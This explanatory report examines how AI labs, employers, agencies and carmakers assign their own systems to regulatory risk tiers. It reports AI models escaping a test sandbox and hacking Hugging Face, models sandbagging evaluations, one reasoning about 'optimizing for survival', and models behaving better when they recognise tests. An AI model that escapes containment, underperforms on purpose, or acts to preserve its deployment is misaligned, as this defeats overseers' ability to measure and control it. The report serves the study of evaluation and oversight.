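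SB 53 lets companies set their own thresholds, so if a company's document is ambiguous, its legal duty is too. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because a developer can adopt almost any plan it likes and change it when needed. OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied and that its Safety Advisory Group had confirmed that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous.

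California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026, there was no public ruling on the allegation that OpenAI had broken the law.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 provided much stronger evidence about the autonomy of OpenAI's models. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the only service connecting their isolated environment to the outside, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a later complaint by California.

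Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to get the answers to their test. METR investigated in August and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

After this, both readings of the February clause gave the same result for these models. They were High in cybersecurity and had worked for days without direction, so OpenAI would need misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use under either reading. However, the models had escaped from a test, and a rule about internal *use* may not cover tests. OpenAI said in August that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and major training runs, and had not covered every run in which models used tools.

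A new dispute began about whether the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by either of two routes:

- It finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, critical systems without human help.
- It devises and carries out a novel attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

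In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (2026), Calvin said the unreleased model looked "awfully like" a Critical one. Johnston agreed that it did on a plain reading, but noted that the attack might not have involved flaws of "all severity levels". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the model was not Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked.

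Each route requires a model to meet several conditions at once, so a lab can argue that the model falls short by disputing any one of them. The break-in is weak evidence for the first route, because two companies' systems are not "many". It fits the second much better, but it is still unclear whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target and whether the strategy was "novel". OpenAI had not defined either term precisely.

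OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. On 7 August, OpenAI said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but its announcement gave no separate rating for the unreleased model.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident either. KQED explains that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway and later asked California for a tougher law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

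California sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and the case has not yet been decided. According to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified.

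### The first Critical rating

OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to a later model, Astra, which had no part in the attack.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announces that it cannot rule out Critical, and pauses work on Astra that does not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Reports a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
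| 28 August | Restarts the large run |
| 1 September | Rates Astra Critical |
| 3 September | Releases it as GPT-6 Astra |

The evidence was strong by then. OpenAI reported that Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running the browser. Astra had also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

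Outside tests mostly support the view that Astra was a large step up. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% for Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the multi-stage test that GPT-5.3-Codex had failed completely. Neither Astra nor Sol solved any challenge in the "Elite" class of another Irregular test, so a Critical rating does not mean that a model can break into every system.

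*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, 1 December) reports that both models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute (AISI) had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI still considered the result to support both models' Critical ratings. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the same network, which fits OpenAI's decision to rate it only High, but the test didn't show what hundreds of agents and a stronger unreleased model could do together.

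It is harder to judge how well OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. It stopped some of the work on Astra but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. The framework required a halt only until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet "a Critical standard", but it did not define that standard. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, when it could no longer rule out Critical, it was still promising a revision.

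OpenAI therefore set the safeguard requirements when the model was nearly ready for release. The safeguards were substantial. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of disguised cyberattack prompts, up from 59% for Sol. But outsiders had no standard, fixed in advance, to judge the safeguards against.

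### Higher ratings than the evidence required

In the Astra and Codex cases, OpenAI also used precautionary classification, as it had in biology in 2025.

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Anthropic said it had not determined that the model had passed the threshold for these protections, only that it could no longer clearly rule this out. In one of its trials, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% on average with the model's help and 25% with only the internet. Anthropic did not consider this proof of catastrophic ability, but the result no longer left a safe margin below the threshold.

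These cases suggest that labs do not always choose the lowest tier they can defend. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted extra expense and, for Astra, some delay. But a lab can rate a model cautiously and still interpret the resulting duties narrowly, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Caution is also easier when the lab has already built the safeguards. Anthropic had prepared its ASL-3 measures before releasing Claude Opus 4, so the higher rating did not require it to hold the model back.

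### Rules that changed as models approached them

A lab can also change the rule instead of the model's rating. Some of the clearest rule changes came within weeks of a model reaching the relevant level, or just before a law took effect.

| Date | Change | Lab's reason | Critics' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security must withstand, about a week before it first applies ASL-3 | It presented the change as setting the standard's scope | It lowered the bar just in time to meet it |
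| Around the end of 2025 | Anthropic publishes a separate compliance framework shortly before SB 53 takes effect | To satisfy the new law | The binding document is much thinner than the voluntary one |
| February 2026 | OpenAI states that misalignment safeguards depend on autonomy, in the system card of the model concerned | To clarify ambiguous wording | It should have changed the framework before the release |
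| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its general commitment to pause | Stopping alone does not help if competitors continue | Commercial pressure overrode the commitment |

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, made the first criticism. Gallagher made the second and fourth, and says Anthropic's compliance framework defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them.

OpenAI took a similar step on 28 May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the new laws (OpenAI, 2026). It names this document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations but does not set a fixed list of safeguards for each tier. To bring the Midas Project's complaint against a later model, someone would first have to show that the law also covers the Preparedness Framework.

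Labs can have good reasons to revise a threshold when a model comes close to it, because that is when they learn most about the threshold, and some early thresholds were crude. The timing alone therefore doesn't show bad faith. Whether revisions mostly loosen a lab's commitments over time should be better evidence, and on that point the critics have a fair case. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

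Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. His account is evidence that the thresholds gave people a reason to understate a model's capabilities, but not that anyone did so.

### A score one point under the line

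xAI's framework has an unusually exact cut-off. In August 2025, the company promised to deploy systems only if they were dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical commentary, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that this was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. Yet *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) says xAI ran its general safety tests because people could use the model that way. xAI released the model despite publishing a score well above its threshold, so it did not game the measurement.

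In November it released Grok 4.1. Gallagher reports a score of 49% for the version that reasons before it answers, just inside the limit. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but the comparison makes sense only if it measures dishonesty.)

A single score of 49% can't show that models bunch just below the 50% limit, though it looks suspicious. The score is also weak evidence that the model met the standard. On a test with 1,000 independent questions, a model with a true dishonesty rate of 51% would score 49% or lower about one time in ten. A lab that tested several versions and released the first to score under 50% could therefore pass by luck, without making the model more honest. No published evidence shows that xAI did this.

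### Models that hold back

A model can also score below a threshold by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues found that leading models could follow instructions to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while still doing well on general ones. Because the researchers asked for this behaviour, the finding doesn't show that models sandbag without being told to.

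*Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models would deliberately underperform without being asked to. The researchers gave models an arithmetic test and a file that described the consequences of the score. When the file gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a reason to do well, it got 99% right. When the file said that developers would remove its mathematical ability if it scored above 50%, it got 34%. In effect, the model responded to a threshold at which the consequences of its score changed. The setting was artificial, because the researchers put the incentive where the model would find it.

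In 2026, Apollo Research tested GPT-5.3-Codex before its release and reported in OpenAI's system card that the model sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when it had been given no goal that would explain this. In some cases the model reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment. Apollo found low overall rates of covert deception, similar to those of earlier models.

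The biology result could not lower the model's tier, because OpenAI already treated the model as High in biology. The model's rating for AI self-improvement is more vulnerable to sandbagging, because OpenAI ruled out High based on two tests on which the model did about as well as its predecessor or slightly worse. Under its framework, OpenAI should respond to sandbagging either with methods that overcome it or with a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability, but it described neither for these two tests. Apollo did not report sandbagging on them, so this gap in OpenAI's argument is not evidence that the rating was wrong.

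How much sandbagging it takes to change a rating depends on how the lab counts. On the Cyber Range, one success in 16 attempts is a pass, so a model that holds back occasionally will still pass. CVE-Bench measures the average success rate. If GPT-5.3-Codex had deliberately failed a tenth of the attempts it would otherwise have passed, its score would have been

0.90 × 0.9 = 81%

That is lower than the 87% scored by GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI rated below High. OpenAI required strong results on all three tests, so a low score on this one alone could have kept the new model out of High.

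### Models that recognise tests

A model's ability to recognise tests can be a problem even if it doesn't underperform on purpose, because it may behave better when it thinks someone is watching. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) examined whether models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given a random test and a random real case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgements would pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

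*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) examined whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Anti-scheming training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% across a large set of tests. But the models often reasoned that they were being tested, and this awareness reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement might disappear in real use.

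AISI had the same difficulty in October 2026, when it replayed an incident from one of its own cyber tests with several Claude models. Newer models attacked less but more often said they were being tested.

Different tests can rank models in opposite orders. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and set traps to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But AISI reported on 28 September that in its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests measured different behaviour, so both results can be right, but a lab that used only the first test would be much more reassured about Astra.

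For a capability rating, all this makes a low score less informative than a high one, because a model can hide an ability but can't easily fake one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is over a threshold, and that an honest test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time in either direction. After a score below the line, the chance that the model is really over it is

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

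If a fifth of the dangerous models that the test would have caught deliberately underperform and pass, the share of dangerous models it misses rises from 10% to 28%, and the chance rises to about 12%. The lab would see the same score in both cases.

### Labs that test too little

A model can also score low because the lab gave it too little time, poor tools or an easy set of tasks. Outsiders who see only the score cannot tell this from sandbagging. Researchers have produced sandbagging in experiments and observed it in a released model, but the evidence that labs deliberately test weakly consists of allegations and a motive, with no published internal record of a decision to test badly.

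On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated reasoning mode, Deep Think, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed to run new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied because Deep Think ran on that model, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week after the release, Google published a separate report for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model. If so, Google had cited the wrong model's evaluations during that week, though this would not show that the further evaluations were weak.

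Some features of OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex made a low rating less likely. OpenAI counted refusals on its biology tests as successes, so that a model that declined to answer would not appear to lack the knowledge. Irregular gave the model up to 1,000 turns per challenge and restarted it when it gave up. The tests were weakest on autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for it, yet a finding of "no evidence" removed a duty.

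An outside team with enough access could sometimes tell whether a low score came from too little testing or from sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities. If better tools and more time raise the score sharply, the lab probably tested too little. Sandbagging is harder to establish. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which one team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones did. Further training on the task brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score after training does not prove that a model had been hiding its abilities.

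## Employers, agencies and carmakers that classify their own systems

US federal agencies, carmakers and New York City employers already decide which tier their own systems belong in, and outsiders can count at least some of the results. The EU AI Act's high-risk duties, by contrast, don't apply until December 2027.

If few systems end up in the higher tier, their owners may be gaming the rule. They may also sincerely doubt that it covers their systems, or they may never have checked. We can rarely tell which from the counts alone.

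### New York City's test for hiring tools

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The law, Local Law 144, covers software that "substantially assists" or replaces a person's discretion in hiring or promotion. The city's rules define this as any one of three uses of the tool's output, such as a score or ranking:

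covered = (only factor considered) OR (heaviest single criterion) OR (overrules conclusions from other factors)

The second condition can exempt the more influential of two tools. If one employer gives a tool's score 49% of the weight and an interview 51%, the tool is not covered, as long as the employer doesn't also use the score to overrule people. If another employer gives the score 34% and an interview and a work sample 33% each, the tool is covered, although it has less influence. The second employer could arguably escape the law by merging the interview and the work sample into one "human assessment" worth 66%, without changing who gets hired.

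Few recruiters write down how much weight they give each criterion, so an employer often has to guess which one counts most, and nobody has to approve the guess. Wright and colleagues point out that two employers with identical software can have different duties because they describe their internal processes differently.

### What 391 employers published

In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Wright and colleagues checked what they found:

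| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants.

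We can't calculate a compliance rate from these figures, because nobody knows how many of the employers used a covered tool. The share of covered employers that published an audit would be about 10% if half of the 267 used such a tool, and about 50% if only a tenth did. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was never subject to it.

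The researchers also wrote to employers and received 26 replies. In 23 of them, the employer said the law did not apply to it. One company said it used such tools widely but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that other employers also gave up the tools after the law took effect. A missing audit can therefore mean that the law led an employer to avoid the tools.

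The published audits contain better evidence of avoidance. An audit reports *impact ratios*, which compare how often a tool selects members of different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, but US regulators and courts often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Of the 386 ratios employers had published, only nine were below 0.8. Yet people in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of 0.8. If even a tenth of all ratios were below 0.8, a representative set of 386 would include about 39 of them.

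Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Employers could have a financial motive for this, because the penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year, while a bad ratio could help someone win a larger discrimination case. These are anonymous recollections, and Wright and colleagues accept that their data can't prove selective publication. If this happened, those employers broke the law rather than lawfully avoiding it, and their freedom to decide whether it covered them made the violation hard to detect.

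### The state's audit of the city

New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

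Fewer than 17 of the 32 companies may have broken the law, because one company can have several problems. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. The comparison suggests that the city checked these companies badly, but it can't show how many others had wrongly decided that the law did not cover them, because all 32 had published something.

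The city relied on complaints to find those employers. When the comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of the violation. Applicants also have little basis for a complaint if an employer never tells them it used a tool.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all of the potential violations the comptroller had found. A department that receives few complaints and doesn't search for violations would see little evidence of them even if they were widespread, so its reply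 is weak evidence that employers complied. The audit mainly documents the regulator's neglect and doesn't establish how much gaming that neglect allowed.

### US agencies and the "principal basis" test

US federal agencies have to explain themselves more than New York employers do. Under a memorandum from the White House's budget office, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a use of AI is *high-impact* if it meets a joint condition:

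high-impact = (output is a principal basis for a decision or action) AND (that decision or action significantly affects rights or safety)

High-impact uses need testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained operators and, where appropriate, a way for people to appeal. OMB presumes that some categories, such as medical devices and biometric identification, are high-impact. An agency official can overturn the presumption in writing. The official must notify the agency's own chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary of its reasons, but OMB receives the decision only if OMB asks for it.

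The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 AI uses from 41 agencies, not counting the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The agencies classed 445 as high-impact and another 110 as presumed high-impact but "determined not" to be. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that the second category was new that year. Agencies overturned at least 19.8% of the presumptions (110 of 555), and the share is higher if some of the 445 were never presumed high-impact.

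AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally of OMB's file, shows how much agencies differ:

| Agency | Uses listed | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

Most of NASA's listed uses are research, which plausibly explains its classifications. The health department's are harder to explain. It overturned the presumption for 13 uses and kept only two in the higher tier, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* The department did not answer FedScoop's questions. FedScoop found that Homeland Security also appeared to use the exemption heavily.

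Agencies mostly justified these exemptions by saying that the output was not a principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, called this test "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, would ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, because that is much easier to establish. However, her test would also cover a search tool that an official consults once and ignores.

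### A triage tool that became an extraction tool

Two inventory entries from the health department show what outsiders would need to know to check a classification. The department's refugee office receives hundreds of "notices of concern" a day about the safety of children who have left its care. In 2024 it listed a tool that reviewed these notices and recommended which to handle first, and it classed the tool as affecting safety. The 2025 inventory has a very similar entry, under a new title, for a tool that extracts facts from the notices and checks that they are complete. This entry doesn't mention priorities, and the department determined that the use was not high-impact.

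The department may have removed the ranking function, which would reduce the tool's influence on which child gets help first, or it may have only relabelled the tool while staff still use its output to decide what to read first. The published justification is about two sentences long and is consistent with either possibility.

The wider figures don't establish whether agencies are gaming the tiers. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. About 85% of those in the higher tier in 2024 stayed there, while 32 moved down and eight others moved up. Nine of the 32 were law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including tools that help the FBI sort threats. Agencies cited the "principal basis" test for more than half of the 32 downgrades. As Brookings describes it, the previous administration's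 test also covered AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome, so some downgrades probably resulted from the new wording. The share that stayed in the higher tier is evidence against widespread gaming, at least among uses that kept the same name.

### Changes around the compliance deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the safeguards to high-impact uses or stop using them. Several changed their inventories at about that time or in the following months, as FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) report:

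| Use | Change | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|
| Two Copilot office assistants at an Energy Department laboratory | High-impact to not high-impact | None |
| Records-management system at the Environmental Protection Agency | High-impact to not high-impact | Routine checks |
| Four uses at Veterans Affairs | Deployed to pre-deployment or retired | Not reported |
| Customs and Border Protection's mobile identity tool for travellers | High-impact to "determined not" | None |
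| Homeland Security's search tool for visa records | High-impact to "determined not" | It only helps officers search |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement's licence-plate reader | Deployed to pilot | None |

Each change removed or loosened the duty to apply the safeguards. Pilot programs are exempt if they are small and brief and the chief AI officer approves them, but agencies should still apply the safeguards where practicable.

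The deadline gave agencies an incentive to classify systems below high-impact, but it also gave honest officials a reason to check their lists. The Energy Department's change looks like an ordinary correction, because a general office assistant is seldom a principal basis for a decision. Homeland Security's relabelling of its licence-plate reader as a pilot is more suspicious, because the department had reported the system as operational since September 2025, and a new label doesn't change the fact that it had been in use for months. At the same time, the department moved an airport-screening tool up to high-impact.

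Downgrading a use also removes the information that outsiders need to judge the downgrade. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to report safeguards only for deployed uses that they themselves class as high-impact. When Customs and Border Protection downgraded its identity tool, it erased the safeguard details it had published.

Neglect explains at least as much as gaming does here. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. An agency that can omit that information without consequence has little need to argue for a lower tier. Veterans Affairs, which has by far the most high-impact uses, eventually supplied it for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses.

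### Dutch systems without a risk assessment

In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the central government's spending and performance, surveyed 70 government organisations for its report *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024). The organisations reported 433 AI systems and had not assessed the risks of more than half of them. They put most of their systems in the "minimal risk" tier. Only 5% of the systems were in the public register of algorithms.

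The court's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, saw "an incentive to classify an AI system as minimal risk", because the government assesses its own systems and a low tier has fewer requirements. But the court did not report that any organisation had knowingly chosen too low a tier.

The low classifications may often be right, since about two-thirds of the systems mainly support internal work, such as turning speech into text. Many of the classifications were also provisional. In slides on the court's findings, van Noordt (2024) quotes an organisation that had put simple AI and AI without external effects in the minimal tier, and advanced text and image processing in the "limited" tier. The organisation expected to reclassify some systems once it did the work properly. It had confused technical sophistication with risk, whereas the EU AI Act's tiers depend mainly on what a system is used for.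 There is direct evidence for neglect and confusion as explanations of the Dutch numbers, but the only support for gaming is that organisations had a motive.

### Who drives, who watches and who takes over

Carmakers classify their driving software on a scale from SAE International, an engineers' association. A feature's level depends on who does three jobs:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when the system can't cope |
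|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system requests it |
| 4 | System, in set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, everywhere | System | System |

Level 3 of the SAE standard requires the system to both drive and watch the road. If the driver still has to watch, the feature stays at Level 2 however well it drives. The standard has no test for the level, so the manufacturer assigns it based on what the feature was designed to do. A car that goes a month without needing its driver is still Level 2 if the manufacturer designed it for a driver to supervise.

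California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles have applied from Level 3 upwards. A company testing such a car has needed trained test drivers and a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. It has also had to report collisions and file an annual report of every time the automation disengaged during a test.

In late 2020 Tesla told the department that its feature for city streets, part of the package it sold as "Full Self-Driving", was Level 2 and would remain so after its general release. Tesla said the driver had to supervise constantly, and listed things the feature could not reliably handle, such as road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones. The department accepted the Level 2 classification. Tesla's customers could therefore use the unfinished feature on public roads without Tesla having to report its disengagements.

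Two critics, the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen, argued that Tesla's design intent was to develop a car that drives itself, so its customers were in effect testing an early Level 4 system. In January 2022 the department told Tesla that it was reconsidering its position, partly because of federal investigations and videos of dangerous driving.

The department brought a formal case that July, but it was about advertising. In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing had misled buyers about what the cars could do. In February 2026 it said Tesla had corrected the marketing, and it did not carry out its threat to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars. Neither decision changed the feature's level.

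Tesla's classification fits the standard's wording, and its drivers did have to supervise the car. The term "avoision" applies only if Tesla kept that requirement mainly to avoid the testing rules. The feature's known limitations are a good reason to doubt this, because a car that may not respond to an ambulance needs a driver who is watching.

The Tesla case is stronger evidence of a flaw in the rule. Tesla told the regulator that a product needed constant supervision, but sold it under a name that suggested that it didn't. The SAE level was based on what Tesla told the regulator. The EU AI Act takes a provider's sales materials into account when it defines a system's intended purpose, so a similar contradiction under that law could affect the system's tier. Regulators can also limit the problem by applying some duties to both tiers. Since 2021, a federal order has required carmakers to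 report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems too.

### How a person keeps a system in the lower tier

Software can stay in the lower tier in New York, in Washington and in California because a person formally has the more important job:

| Rule | Role that keeps the system in the lower tier | Who decides whether the person has that role |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Recruiters give another criterion at least as much weight as the tool's output, and don't let the output overrule other factors | Employer |
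| US federal AI policy | Officials have some other principal basis for the decision | Agency |
| SAE Level 2 | The driver watches the road | Carmaker |

This distinction is often sensible, because a recruiter who reads every application carefully reduces the harm a bad score can do. But an outsider can hardly tell whether anyone does this. Yew and colleagues note an argument that companies can sometimes avoid US medical-device regulation in the same way, by having a medical professional review the software's output.

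Some rules try to keep nominal human review from lowering a system's class. Under the EU's draft guidelines, having a human reviewer doesn't change the class, and OMB allows a high-impact classification "whether there is or is not human oversight". Homeland Security had exempted some uses under the previous administration's policy because a person reviewed the output, according to an analysis in Just Security. An agency can no longer rely on that fact alone. It can still argue that the reviewer weighs several factors and that the output is not a principal basis for the decision. This argument is stronger, but it depends on how much the reviewer actually relies on the output.

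### Whether reviewers change outcomes

Experiments show that reviewers often accept a machine's mistakes. Anthropic's paid testers, for example, accepted most of the dangerous commands planted in their coding sessions. Medical training reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 45% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 80% and 20% correctly.

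Good evidence from real decisions supports the other side. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a US child-abuse hotline where a technical fault had produced some incorrect risk scores. The staff who decided which calls to investigate were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had also heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, whereas the radiologists had only the same image that the AI had supposedly analysed. This suggests that reviewers are most useful when they have information the software lacks, though the two jobs differ in many other ways.

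The rate at which reviewers override software doesn't measure its influence on their decisions. Suppose a tool flags 100 benefit claimants for possible fraud, and officials clear 40 and investigate 60, an override rate of 40%. If they would have investigated only five of these people without the flags, the tool caused 55 of the investigations, and it would be hard to deny that its output was a principal basis for them.

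An agency or employer could measure how much a tool influences decisions by hiding its output, such as an applicant's score, in a random sample of cases and comparing those decisions with the rest. The comparison would take some staff time, and it would be unsuitable where withholding a warning could put someone in danger. For most hiring and benefits tools, though, a measurement of the tool's influence would replace arguments about words such as "substantially" and "principal". OMB requires testing before deployment only for uses that an agency has already classed as high-impact, so an agency can decide that a tool has little influence without measuring it.
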